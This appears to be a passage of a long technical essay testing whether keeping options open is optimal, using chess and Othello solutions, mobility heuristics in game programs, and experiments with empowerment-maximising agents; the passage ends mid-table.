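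G. E. Barbier, who wrote a chess column in Glasgow, published the position as a draw in 1895. Fernando Saavedra, a priest who lived in the city, pointed out the winning promotion to a rook. The more mobile piece is sometimes the right choice, even in this ending. Tablebases show that if Black moves its king to b2 earlier in the main line, White can win only by promoting to a queen.

This example does not contradict Tarsney's results, because his inclusion condition compares the outcomes an agent can bring about. A queen gives White more moves than a rook but not more outcomes, since White can force a win only with the rook. An agent can therefore have more actions available and still have less control over the result.

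#### Giving up the last piece

The same ending contains a sound sacrifice, meaning one that gives up a piece and achieves the best possible result. After White promotes to a queen, Black has 15 legal moves. Fourteen of them lose, either to checkmate within a few moves or by giving up the rook for nothing. The other moves the rook, Black's only piece besides the king, to c4, where White has to capture it. Black then has no legal moves, so the game is a draw by stalemate.

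Taking away the opponent's options can also be a mistake. Silver (2022), in *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases*, describes a composed chess problem whose published solution ends when Black's rook stalemates White by capturing a queen. Marc Bourzutschky's tablebases for certain eight-piece endings show that the capture gives up a win, which Black could have secured with either of two other rook moves. According to Silver, not taking a queen was so contrary to instinct that nobody had considered the alternatives.

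Each of these positions refutes claim A as a general rule, because it contains either a perfect move that a player following the count would reject or a larger set of moves with a worse result. Composers and textbook writers choose such positions because the correct move is surprising, so the positions don't show how often the count is wrong.

### What the solution of Othello can test

Mobility is a strong guide to good play in Othello, so the game might seem a better test of the heuristic. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The player with more discs at the end wins.

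*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) proved by computer that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw. The game has roughly 10²⁸ possible positions, too many to examine one by one, so Takizawa chose 2,587 positions with 50 empty squares whose results would together settle the starting position. Takizawa predicted the result of each and confirmed the predictions by solving about 1.5 billion later positions.

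This is a weak solution, so it covers the starting position and shows how to secure the draw from there. The proof can skip many moves because once one reply is shown to be good enough for a player, the exact values of the others don't matter. Takizawa also built a program that never loses from the starting position, but he doesn't guarantee that it will exploit an opponent's blunder.

If a player who always maximises mobility loses to the program, the player must have made at least one mistake, though the result doesn't show where. If the player draws, it may have made mistakes that the program didn't exploit.

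The start of Takizawa's perfect game shows the same limitation. Black's four possible first moves are equivalent by symmetry. After Black plays F5, White has three replies, which affect mobility as follows.

| White's reply | White's moves if it could move again at once | Black's legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| D6 | 4 | 5 |
| F4 | 5 | 5 |
| F6 | 5 | 4 |

The perfect game continues with D6, which leaves White with the fewest moves of the three and restricts Black less than F6 does. A perfect move therefore doesn't have to be a mobile one. But we can't tell from the game record alone whether F6, which does best on both counts, also holds the draw. If it does, following the heuristic is not a mistake here. To judge the heuristic, we need to know the value of the move it picks.

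### Mobility as a way to break ties

*Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2026) defines a kind of solution that comes much closer to meeting this need. One player always makes a perfect move, using a fixed rule to choose among equally good ones, and the other may make any legal move, however bad. A semi-strong solution gives the exact value of every position that can arise this way, whichever player is the perfect one, along with the perfect player's move.

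Takizawa produced such a solution for six-by-six Othello, which stores about 97 million positions. An attempt to list every legal position reached more than 4.4 trillion before storage ran out, with only 25 of the 36 squares filled.

The solution could be used to test a player who always chooses the move that keeps the most options, by giving that player the side that is free to make mistakes. Because the solution covers every legal move on that side and records values as the final difference in discs, it would show exactly how many discs each of the player's moves gave away. Takizawa did not run this experiment, which would test the heuristic only in positions that arise against a perfect opponent.

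Takizawa's work uses mobility in two ways, neither of which gives it priority over the goal. One is to help decide which moves the solver examines first. The features that set this order include the number of legal moves, the value of each square and the number of discs that can no longer change colour. A good order saves a great deal of computation, but the order does not affect the result.

The other use, proposed for future work, is to choose between equally good moves by estimating how many moves the free player will have later. Takizawa requires any such rule to preserve the value of the position first. A semi-strong solution must give exact values and perfect moves, so a solver cannot accept even a slightly worse move for the sake of mobility.

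This tie-break is meant to save storage, since the solution has to cover every reply available to the free player. A solver would therefore presumably favour moves that leave the free player fewer choices. The option-keeping heuristic is very different, because it uses the number of options to decide which move is best rather than to break ties.

### Scoring a rule against a full solution

With tablebases, researchers can measure how often a rule for choosing moves goes wrong. Haque, Wei and Müller did this for Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that relies on a neural network, in *On the Road to Perfection?*. They tested it on endings with three and four pieces, in positions where some legal moves give a worse result than others. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so the program didn't have to find the quickest win.

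In endings with a king and queen against a king and rook, the stronger of two networks chose a wrong move in 4,011 of about 1.58 million positions when it played its top-ranked move. A short search through possible continuations reduced that to 46. Haque and colleagues did not test a rule based on mobility, but a researcher could do so with their method just by replacing the network with a program that picks whichever move leaves the most legal moves.

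Nim is simple enough to score by hand. There are 45 positions with two unequal heaps of 1 to 10 counters each. If the player who takes the last counter wins, the player to move can always win from these positions, but only by making the heaps equal. The table shows how often five rules lead to that move, with ties broken at random.

| Rule | Share of positions in which it finds the winning move |
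|---|---|
| Leave the most legal moves | 10% |
| Leave the fewest legal moves | 0% |
| Choose any legal move at random | 11% |
| Guarantee yourself the most legal moves on your next turn | 43% |
| Make the heaps equal | 100% |

Under the simple option-keeping rule, the player takes one counter. This move wins only if the heaps differ by one, as they do in nine of the 45 positions, and the player takes the counter from the larger heap. The rule therefore does no better than choosing at random. Under the opposite rule, the player takes the whole larger heap, and the opponent wins immediately by taking the other.

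The rule that scores 43% picks the move that leaves the player the most legal moves after the opponent's most restrictive reply. From heaps of 5 and 1, taking one counter from the 5 leaves five legal moves, but the opponent can cut these to one by removing the heap of 4. Taking four counters leaves two legal moves, and any reply leaves the player one. The rule therefore ranks the two moves equally, whereas the simple count ranks taking one counter, which loses, well ahead.

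If the heaps contain a and b counters, with a larger than b, a player can guarantee itself at most b available moves on its next turn, by reducing the larger heap to any size from b to a − 1. Only one of these a − b moves wins, so a player who chooses among them at random finds it with probability 1/(a − b). That probability is 1 for heaps of 10 and 9, and 1/9 for heaps of 10 and 1.

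## Game programs: why counting moves helps players who cannot see the end

Nobody has a complete table of perfect moves for chess or full-size Othello, so in the middle of a game a program has to choose a move before it can calculate how the game will end. Counting moves did no better than chance in Nim, but for decades it helped chess and Othello programs play well.

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes how a chess program can work. The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own moves after those, and so on, as far ahead as time allows. A ply is one move by one player, and a leaf is a position where the search stops. An evaluation function scores each leaf, with higher scores for positions that look better for the program.

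The program then works backwards from the leaves, assuming it will pick the highest number on its own turns and the opponent will pick the lowest. This procedure is called minimax. If one move allows replies scored 4 and −1, and another allows replies scored 2 and 1, the program chooses the second because its worst case is 1 instead of −1.

If every line of the search reached the end of the game, minimax would find a perfect move. Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible chess games, so a program has to stop searching early and estimate how good the position is. His example evaluation function counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with deductions for weak pawns. It also adds 0.1 for each legal move the program has beyond the opponent's total, so ten extra moves are worth as much as a pawn.

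At a leaf, the program uses mobility to estimate whether a strong move is available, because it hasn't examined the moves themselves. Some may be strong and others may be blunders, but the more there are, the better the chance that at least one is strong.

### What tournament games can show

Slater (1950), in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, reports that in 350 games by chess masters, one player had won material by move 20 in only 98, so a program needs a guide other than material for much of the game. In 78 games that ended in a win by move 40, the winners had more legal moves on average than the losers, and the gap grew as the game went on.

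Slater then took the games in which neither player was ahead in material at move 20. He gives their number as 380, which doesn't fit his other counts. He measured White's lead in mobility, M, on a scale from −1 to +1, presumably by dividing the difference in legal moves by the total. White's share of wins minus Black's share came close to a straight line:

0.086 + 1.658M.

If White has 33 legal moves and Black has 27, M is 0.1 and the formula gives about 0.25. An extra pawn at move 20 was worth almost the same to White, at 0.27.

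Mobility was much less reliable for predicting single games. If mistaking a win for a draw counts as one point of error and mistaking a win for a loss counts as two, guessing at random among a win, a draw and a loss gives an error of 89 points per hundred games. Ranking the games by mobility reduced the error to 63, and ranking them by mobility and material together reduced it to 55. Slater called this efficiency "rather low", but noted that players often lose or draw positions they should have won. He estimated that the mistakes world champion Alexander Alekhine identified in his notes on tournament games would alone account for about 40 points.

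Alan Turing responded to these figures in *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer* (MacDonald, Stumpers and Turing). He warned that mobility might be a useful sign of who is ahead in normal play without being wise to maximise. Concluding from the figures that players should maximise it, he said, would be like studying the laundry of men in various positions and deciding that the way to get ahead in life is to send a lot of shirts to the wash.

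Winning can produce mobility. Barthelemy (2023), in *Statistical analysis of chess games*, found that the winners of 2,977 rapid and blitz games generally ended with more legal moves, partly because they had more pieces left. Slater had excluded games with a material lead at move 20, so extra pieces don't explain his main result. He also replied to Turing that a lead in mobility usually appears several moves before any other sign of an advantage. But a stronger player might gain mobility first and win later for some other reason, so this order doesn't show that mobility causes wins. A better test is to make a player pursue mobility and see whether it wins.

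### Iago

The Othello program Iago pursued mobility, among other things. In *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program*, its programmer, Rosenbloom, explains that the obvious strategy of capturing as many discs as possible fails, although the player with the most discs at the end wins. After 30 moves of one game, Iago had 2 discs and a program called The Moor had 32. Iago could still recapture The Moor's discs, and The Moor had so few moves to choose from that Iago could force it into bad ones. Iago won 51 to 13.

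An early version of Iago gave each square a fixed value and added up the squares it held. In June 1980 it came fifth out of eight in a tournament and lost to both human players. One of them, the world champion Hiroshi Inoue, made six moves in a row while Iago had no legal move. Rosenbloom then wrote a new evaluation function that included mobility, and in January 1981 Iago won all eight of its games in a tournament of twenty programs.

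The new version searched about six plies ahead. It scored current mobility as

1000 × (p − o)/(p + o + 2),

where p is Iago's count of available moves and o is the opponent's, with squares open to only one player counting double. A lead of 4 to 1 scores 428, while a lead of 15 to 11 scores only 142, because a player with one move left is much easier to force into a mistake. Iago also estimated potential mobility, partly by counting the opponent's discs next to empty squares, where Iago might later be able to capture.

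Rosenbloom's formula gave control of the edges more weight than mobility. At move 30, the weights were 499 for edge control, 105 for current mobility and 99 for potential mobility. Discs in the corners can never change colour, and they help to secure the discs beside them. Iago would therefore give up mobility when it had a chance to gain a secure edge.

Rosenbloom changed several parts of Iago between the two tournaments and moved it to a different computer, so the results don't show how much mobility contributed. One of Iago's wins shows how a count of moves can mislead. Against the program Aldaron, Iago had eleven legal moves at move 42, but seven of them immediately gave up a corner. Because the count treated all legal moves alike, Iago's evaluation had stayed positive through move 40, then collapsed when the search reached the bad moves. Iago won 34–30 only because Aldaron made a mistake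 at move 59.

From about move 46, Iago could search to the end of the game. It then stopped using mobility and looked for a winning move, or for the one that would win by the most discs.

### Random scores that still favour mobility

Beal and Smith (1994) tried a chess program with no knowledge of what makes a position good. It assigned random numbers to the leaves of the search tree and then applied minimax as usual. With a one-ply search, this amounts to choosing a move at random, but the program's play improved rapidly as they increased the depth.

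A deeper search also finds more checkmates, which could have explained the improvement. According to *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees* (Levene and Fenner, 2001), Beal and Smith therefore let the opposing program recognise finished games to the same depth. The program with random scores still beat this opponent, which chose its moves at random.

It did so because the best of many random numbers tends to be higher than the best of a few. If the scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the best of n scores averages n/(n + 1), as at the fork, and by symmetry the lowest averages 1/(n + 1). With two moves, the best score therefore averages 2/3 and the lowest 1/3. With nine moves, the averages are 9/10 and 1/10.

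| Moves available | Average score if the program chooses | Average score if the opponent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

If the program will choose the next move, it prefers the position with nine moves to the one with two 9 times out of 11, or 82% of the time. If the opponent will choose, the program prefers the position with two moves, also 82% of the time. Minimax therefore tends to increase the program's own mobility and restrict the opponent's, even though it isn't programmed to count moves.

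Levene and Fenner proved a general version of this, under the simplifying assumption that, after any given move, all positions at the same depth have the same number of moves. One move dominates another if, at every later stage of the search, it leaves the program with no fewer choices and the opponent with no more, and at some stage it leaves the program with more or the opponent with fewer. Minimax with random scores is more likely to choose the dominating move.

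In one example, move A allows two replies, each of which leaves the program three moves. Move B allows three replies, each of which leaves it two. Both lead to six leaves, so counting reachable positions can't distinguish them. But A dominates B because it gives the program more choice and the opponent less, and with uniform scores the program chooses A about 75% of the time. If B instead allows only one reply, which leaves the program two moves, neither move dominates, because A gives both the program and the opponent more choice. The program then chooses A 45% of the time.

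The theorem explains which moves the program prefers, but to explain why those moves are good, Levene and Fenner have to assume that increasing one's own choices and restricting the opponent's is good play in the game being played. They also show that searching deeper doesn't always help, because a good move can look worse when the program searches a little further.

In *An Answer* (Kaindl and Beal, 1994), Beal explained that he thought random scores reflect the number of moves at every depth of the search, whereas an ordinary mobility count covers only the leaves. He suspected that random scores might even work better in very deep searches. He expected Go to be an exception, because both players usually have the same number of moves and that number falls steadily whatever they do. Random scores might then measure nothing useful unless the program also counted captured stones.

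This experiment tests what happens when a player favours mobility, which Slater's statistics did not, and it supports his view that mobility helps cause good results. But the effect is small by the standards of ordinary chess programs. In *Questions for the Stockfish team*, Rasjid and Shawul discuss a program with random scores that took only 7 points from 300 games against TSCP, a simple program with a normal evaluation function. Shawul attributed its few wins to its ability to find short checkmates.

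### When extra moves are worth having

The value of extra moves depends on what a player will know when it has to choose among them. Suppose again that one position offers two moves and another offers nine, but that the numbers between 0 and 1 are now the moves' true values, independent and uniform. Three players decide which position to enter:

- One will still be unable to tell good moves from bad when it arrives. It will choose at random and average 0.5 in either position, so the extra moves are worth nothing to it.
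- One can't see the values yet but will see them on arrival. It averages 0.67 with two moves and 0.90 with nine, so it should enter the position with nine.
- One can already see all eleven values. It enters whichever position contains the best move, which is the one with only two moves 18% of the time.

The player that can see everything averages 0.917, so it would lose about 0.017 by always choosing the nine moves. This loss is small only because the values are independent. They were not independent in Iago's game against Aldaron, where most of the eleven moves were bad for the same reason.

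Mobility is therefore most useful to a player that can't see far ahead now but will see more as the game goes on. Likewise, the government deciding whether to build a dam gained from waiting only if it would learn something before it had to choose. Searching deeper reduces the need to count moves if the search shows what the moves are worth. Random scores don't provide that information, so a deeper search only makes the program respond more fully to mobility.

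Whether to restrict the opponent's moves also depends on the opponent's skill. Suppose a player can leave the opponent either two replies or nine, with only one safe reply in each case. A perfect opponent will find the safe reply either way. One that picks at random will go wrong half the time with two replies and 89% of the time with nine, so the player should leave it nine. Restricting the opponent is a better rule when the player doesn't know which replies are safe and expects the opponent to find the best one. When it could, Iago left The Moor only a few moves, all of them bad, which works against any opponent.

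### Learned evaluations

Programmers no longer have to decide how much a legal move is worth. In *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge*, Cohen-Solal (2020) had programs play against themselves for 48 hours to train neural networks to evaluate positions. He compared several learning signals, which are the numbers used to score how each game ended. The plain signal is 1 if the first player wins, −1 if the first player loses and 0 for a draw.

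Another signal, cumulative mobility, uses the average number of moves each player had available per turn. If the first player wins while averaging 12 available moves to the opponent's 8, the signal is 12/8, or 1.5. If the first player wins while averaging 8 to the opponent's 12, the signal is 0.67. Losses get negative numbers in the same way. Any win therefore scores higher than any draw or loss, and mobility only affects rankings among wins and among losses.

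Other signals used the final score, the number of pieces left, or the length of the game, with quick wins and slow defeats valued more highly. Cohen-Solal then had the trained programs play each other while searching only one move ahead, so the results depended mainly on what the networks had learned. The table gives the percentage of matches won.

| Game | Plain signal | Cumulative mobility | Best signal |
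|---|---|---|---|
| Surakarta | 33.5 | 55.6 | Score, 68.9 |
| Amazons | 36.8 | 49.0 | Score, 67.9 |
| Clobber | 43.7 | 53.5 | Cumulative mobility, 53.5 |
| Breakthrough | 39.0 | 43.9 | Game length, 69.5 |
| Lines of Action | 50.9 | 53.7 | Game length, 57.1 |
| Santorini | 42.7 | 43.3 | Game length, 59.7 |
| Othello | 49.8 | 18.5 | Score, 70.6 |

Cumulative mobility beat the plain signal in six of the seven games, although the difference in Santorini is within the margin of error. It was the best signal only in Clobber, where the last player able to move wins. Amazons has the same winning rule, but there the score and both versions of the game-length signal did better. Cohen-Solal did not test mobility in Hex or Outer Open Gomoku, so his overall averages for the two signals cover different games. Across the seven games in the table, mobility averages 45.4% and the plain signal 42.3%.

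The result for Othello is surprising, because mobility helps human players and helped Iago. Cohen-Solal doesn't explain it. One possible reason is that his signal rewards extra moves equally at every stage, whereas a good Othello player builds up mobility in the middle game and then trades it for corners and edges. A network that learns to favor wins with many moves may make that trade too late.

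In *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games*, Cohen-Solal (2025) reports that self-taught general-purpose programs, mainly AlphaZero and his own Athénan, have since overtaken the specialised programs that used to win computer tournaments. Athénan won 16 gold medals at the 2023 Computer Olympiad and 11 in 2024. The networks in these programs may have learned to account for mobility when evaluating positions, but Barthelemy notes that it is still unclear how the strongest chess programs treat such strategic principles.

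Even with a learned evaluation, a search can favour positions with many moves without good reason. If nine moves are equally good and the network's estimates contain independent errors, the highest estimate will probably be too high, and by more than if there were only two moves. Cohen-Solal's search method reduces the risk of choosing a move because of an overestimate by playing the move it has explored most often, rather than the one with the highest value. In his example, a move with a value of 2 that the search selected 30 times is preferable to a move with a value of 5 that it selected only 7 times. This method gave the best results in 17 of 22 games with ten seconds per move, and in all 22 with one second per move.

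## Experiments with agents that maximise empowerment

Chess and Othello programs count available moves as a means of winning. Researchers have also built agents whose only aim is to keep their options open, as measured by empowerment, the most information that an agent's next n actions can carry to its later observations. These experiments show what behaviour the heuristic produces on its own, and in a few cases we can compare it with the behaviour of an agent that has an ordinary goal.

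### How to calculate empowerment

Let A be a sequence of n actions and S the sensor reading that follows it. The mutual information between them, in bits, is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A).

H(S) is the uncertainty about the reading before we know the actions, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know them. Empowerment at a state s is the channel capacity from actions to reading:

Eₙ(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S),

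where p(a) is the probability of each action sequence.

The maximum matters when several actions do the same thing. Suppose one button turns on a red light and two others turn on a green light. Pressing each button with equal probability gives 0.92 bits, because green comes up twice as often as red. Pressing the red button half the time gives 1 bit, which is the empowerment. The agent doesn't have to press the buttons that way, or at all, to have this empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) explain in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that the formula covers only what the agent could do.

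In a deterministic world, the actions determine the reading, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible readings. Noise reduces empowerment. If each of two buttons turns on its own light 90% of the time and the other light 10% of the time, empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1. If each button is equally likely to turn on either light, empowerment is zero.

Most of these agents are greedy. They calculate the empowerment of each state they could enter next and move to the one with the most empowerment.

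### A room with an exit

A small example shows how such an agent differs from one with a goal. A room is divided into a three-by-three grid, and one corner square is an exit that the agent can't come back from. On each turn the agent moves one square up, down, left or right, or stays where it is.

| Square | Places the agent can be after two turns | Two-step empowerment, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 9 | 3.17 |
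| Middle of a side | 7 | 2.81 |
| Ordinary corner | 6 | 2.58 |
| Exit | 1 | 0 |

An agent whose goal is to leave can get from the centre to the exit in two turns, but an agent that maximises two-step empowerment goes to the centre and stays there. The exit adds to the empowerment of nearby squares because leaving is one of the agent's options, even though the agent never leaves. With a horizon of four or more turns, the agent can reach all nine places from any ordinary square, so it has no reason to prefer one of these squares to another, but it still has no reason to leave because the exit has an empowerment of zero.

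When the goal is to leave, this refutes claim A, that keeping more options open is optimal for a given goal. Claim B, that it is optimal for most goals, is more accurate. If the rewards of the nine places are independent draws from the same distribution, a patient agent should end up at the exit for only 1/9 of goals, so avoiding it is right for the other 8/9. But staying at the centre is also right for only 1/9 of goals. With uniform rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that stays there gets 0.5 per step on average, compared with 0.9 for one that goes to the best place. Empowerment can therefore help predict which place most agents will avoid, but it is a poor guide to where they will go.

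### Building bridges and avoiding lava

Salge and colleagues tested empowerment in a three-dimensional block world inspired by Minecraft. On each turn, the agent could move in one of four directions, pick up or place a block on any of six sides, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. Over the horizon of 15 turns, these twelve actions allow about 15 quadrillion sequences, so the agent simulated 1,000 random ones in an exact model of the world and counted the different locations where it ended up.

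Sampling makes this a bounded agent. Suppose 91% of sequences lead to one place and 1% lead to each of nine others. A hundred random sequences will reach fewer than seven of the ten places on average, but would almost certainly reach all ten if the places were equally likely. The agent therefore prefers states whose options are easy to find, much like Turner and colleagues' half-trained agent choosing between the easy and hard states.

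In the first experiment, Salge and colleagues gave the agent three bodies and let each act for 1,000 turns in a narrow column of earth and air. An agent that could climb one block at a time usually dug down, then built staircases with the blocks. A flying agent dug out the middle of the column and destroyed the earth, which was only in its way. An agent that couldn't climb usually stayed on the surface, because digging down would have trapped it. Its empowerment still included all the places it could have dug to. Salge and colleagues mention a variant, sustainable empowerment, that counts only states from which the agent can return.

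In the second experiment, a stream of lava divided the world, and touching it killed the agent. The agent usually picked up a block, placed it over the stream and crossed to the larger side. It did this without planning to build a bridge, because carrying the block and putting it down over the lava each raised the number of places the agent could reach within 15 turns.

In the third experiment, lava spread across the ground every five turns. No agent died in about 50 trials. A dead agent ends up in the same state whatever it does, so death has zero empowerment, and the agent avoided it without any penalty for dying. Most often it stood on a small island, sometimes just one block, and did nothing. The second most common solution was to dig a cave and seal the roof, which left the agent with more places to go than an island did. The greedy rule therefore often left the agent with lower empowerment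 than it could have reached. One likely reason is that the agent temporarily had very few options when it first dropped into the cave.

Salge and colleagues didn't run an optimal agent for comparison. If the only goal was to survive, no agent could have done better in those 50 trials, and they accept that a large penalty for touching lava would probably have taught an agent to avoid it too. They cared more that one rule produced bridges, caves and dams without a separate reward for each. The experiments don't show how well the agent would have done at a task such as reaching a particular block.

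### Sokoban and Pac-Man

In *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv applied empowerment to games in which the player knows the rules but hasn't yet been given a goal. They used a box-pushing puzzle inspired by Sokoban and a predator game inspired by Pac-Man, and report that the method performed quite well in both and chose moves that seemed sensible. They didn't set out to beat the best existing game programs, so their results give little evidence of how close the method comes to optimal play.

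Sokoban's rules suggest where maximising empowerment would succeed and fail. The player has to push boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them. A box in a corner can never move again, which usually makes the puzzle impossible to solve, so avoiding such pushes is a sensible default. But if one of the marked squares is in a corner, the player must push a box there to win.

Anthony and colleagues also saw a problem with looking exactly n steps ahead and ignoring everything after that. They developed a "soft-horizon" version, in which the player roughly predicts the more distant future and keeps a limited set of action sequences that should preserve its later options.

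### Balancing a pole

Agents that maximise empowerment are good at balancing poles. An upright pole is at an unstable fixed point, meaning it stays still if nothing disturbs it but falls at the smallest push. From this position, an agent can choose among many possible outcomes.

A simple model shows how empowerment can be higher at an unstable point than at a stable one. An agent starts at position 0 and can push its position by −1, 0 or 1 on each step. Near an unstable point, its position doubles before each push. After three pushes a, b and c, it is at 4a + 2b + c, which can be any of the 15 whole numbers from −7 to 7. Near a stable point, its position halves before each push, so it ends up between −1.75 and 1.75, and a sensor that reads to the nearest whole number can give only five different readings. Three-step empowerment is 3.91 bits at the unstable point and 2.32 bits at the stable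 one.

*Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz, 2023) reports this preference for unstable fixed points in a comparison of empowerment with two other rules that don't use ordinary rewards. Under the free energy principle, an agent tries to keep its states close to a desired distribution. Under the maximum occupancy principle, an agent tries to vary its actions, and sometimes their results, as much as possible over the long term.

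A longer study by Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, describes the experiments in more detail. In one, the agent pushed a cart with a pole on top, and the trial ended if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the edge. An agent that maximised three-step empowerment kept the pole close to upright and followed paths similar to those of an agent that received a reward of 1 for every step it survived.

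Pole balancing is the closest match in these experiments between maximising empowerment and pursuing an ordinary goal, but the two agents kept the pole up for different reasons. The rewarded agent kept it upright because that position was furthest from the angles that ended the trial. The empowerment agent favoured the upright position because it was unstable. The same preference would be a mistake for a crane operator who wants a load to hang still, because the goal there is the stable position.

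Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also put agents in a grid of four rooms, each with food in a corner. The agents used energy at every step and died if they ran out. An agent that maximised five-step empowerment stood in the middle of a room until its energy was low, went to the food, and then returned to the middle. An agent following the maximum occupancy principle stored energy and roamed through all four rooms.

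Both agents avoid death and could fairly be said to keep their options open, but only one uses them. Even a correct prediction that an agent will keep its options open therefore leaves much of its behaviour undetermined.

### How far ahead to look

The researcher chooses the horizon n, and that choice can determine what the agent does. Suppose an agent that maximises five-step empowerment stands between a small room and a long corridor that leads to a city. If the city is more than five steps away, the agent will prefer the room. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) reports the same kind of short-sightedness in an agent with a five-step horizon, which explored only its immediate surroundings.

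Empowerment doesn't always converge as the horizon n grows. In an appendix to their paper on POWER, Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which empowerment keeps changing depending on whether n is odd or even. The same happens in a town square with three shops if the agent must move on every step and can leave a shop only by returning to the square. Starting from the square, it can be in any of the three shops after an odd number of steps, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits. After an even number of steps it is always back in the square, so its empowerment is zero. POWER does converge in this example. With uniformly distributed rewards, it approaches 5/8 as γ approaches 1, because the agent spends half its time in the square and half in its favourite shop.

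The appendix also compares choices that an agent can make independently with choices that it can't. For example, an agent might spend an afternoon at a café or a museum, then an evening at a cinema or a theatre. In one town, the café leads only to the cinema and the museum only to the theatre. In another, either afternoon can lead to either evening. Whether the agent looks one step ahead or two, it can reach two places in both towns, so its empowerment is 1 bit in each. But someone who likes only the café and the theatre can visit both in the second town and just one in the first. If each place is worth an independent amount between 0 and 1, the best total averages 1.33 in the second town and 1.23 in the first.

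### What the agent counts as a difference

Empowerment depends just as much on which differences the agent can observe. A dial with 1,000 settings gives an agent almost 10 bits of empowerment if its sensors can read every setting, even when the dial isn't connected to anything. A hall with 100 squares gives it only 6.6 bits. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent that maximises empowerment can get stuck playing with any controllable object that has many states, which it compares to people becoming addicted to computer games.

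The problem became more pressing once researchers could train empowerment agents in larger worlds. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained two policies together. One learns a varied set of skills, such as kicking a ball in different directions. The number of skills the agent can carry out from a state with recognisably different results estimates that state's empowerment. The other policy learns to reach states where this estimate is high. Skills can respond to what happens along the way, unlike the fixed action sequences in the block world.

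An agent trained to maximise empowerment was tested in a version of Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft with 22 achievements, such as collecting wood and making tools. After a billion steps of training, the agent reached 7 or 8 achievements per game without any reward for them. The best earlier methods that explored without outside rewards had reached about 5.5. The agent gathered materials, made tools, and fought or avoided monsters. Early in training, it also built a shelter from plants and crafting tables. A second agent, rewarded only for staying alive, learned to survive but didn't learn the more complex crafting.

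Instrumental convergence predicts these behaviours, but Ji and colleagues chose what counted towards the agent's empowerment. In Crafter, they measured only its influence over its inventory. If they had included health and hunger, the agent could have gained empowerment from skills that deliberately lowered its health. An agent whose empowerment depends only on its inventory has reason to gather resources, so this result is weaker evidence that agents with other aims would do the same.

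This choice also changed the agent's behaviour in another of Ji and colleagues' environments, where a simulated four-legged robot shared an arena with a ball. When they counted all 42 variables, including the robot's joints and position, the robot went to the middle of the arena and stayed there. When they counted only the ball's position, it went to the ball. They also warn that a high score doesn't guarantee meaningful behaviour, because in a continuous world an agent can sometimes raise its score with tiny movements that make no practical difference.

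In *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026), empowerment is highest at the centre of an open grid. When the grid contains walls, the centre isn't always the best place by this measure. Gaps in the walls also have high empowerment, because an agent standing in one can quickly go to either side.

Ji and colleagues describe the first stage of each run as accruing power and the second as spending it. The empowerment-seeking policy walks up to the ball, and then a skill takes over to kick it. Without the second stage, the agent would keep many options open without ever using them.

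### Adding empowerment to a goal

One way to make the agent spend its power is to give it a goal as well. The simplest method adds a bonus to the ordinary reward at every step, equal to a weight w multiplied by the empowerment of the agent's current state. The room with the exit shows the danger. Suppose the agent starts at the centre, gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit, and has a discount rate of 0.9. Using two-step empowerment, its two main plans are worth:

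- 0.81 + 5.7w, if it leaves at once;
- 31.7w, if it stays at the centre for good.

The agent stays if w is greater than about 0.03, or greater than about 0.003 at a discount rate of 0.99. Patience makes the problem worse because the agent collects the bonus on every step but receives the reward for leaving only once.

A safer method pays for changes in empowerment. On each step, the bonus is

w × (γ × empowerment of the new state − empowerment of the old state).

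If we discount these bonuses and add them up over time, everything cancels except the first term. Every plan that starts at the centre therefore gets the same total bonus, −3.17w, whether the agent stays or leaves. The bonus doesn't change which plan is best, so empowerment no longer affects what a fully trained agent does. But an agent that is still learning gets an immediate signal when it enters a state with more or fewer options. Like mobility in Takizawa's proposed tie-break, empowerment can help with the search for a good policy without overriding the goal.

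Empowerment can also support a separate planner. Salge and colleagues cite a robot that followed people better when it used empowerment alongside a standard path-planning method.

### Empowering someone else

An assistant often doesn't know what the person it is helping wants. If more options help with most goals, it could try to increase the person's empowerment instead of guessing. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) presents a method in which the assistant tries to increase the mutual information between the person's current action and the states that follow, added up over time. The method calculates this from how the person behaves, not from everything the person could do.

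They also proved a link between empowerment and reward. For a sufficiently patient agent,

average reward ≥ (e/β) × √(empowerment),

where e is about 2.718 and β measures how reliably the person chooses better actions over worse ones. The average is over a wide range of possible goals, spread evenly over all states, and the proof assumes that the person can eventually reach every state. With β fixed, quadrupling empowerment doubles the guaranteed minimum. This is a form of claim B, applied to somebody else's options. It doesn't guarantee that a particular person will be better off, or even that the average will rise, since the average may already be well above the minimum.

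Myers and colleagues tested the assistant in Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare food together. A program trained to imitate human players played the person's part. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens. The older empowerment method, AvE, estimates the person's options from how widely the outcomes of random action sequences vary.

| Kitchen | New empowerment method | Inferring the person's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
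|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
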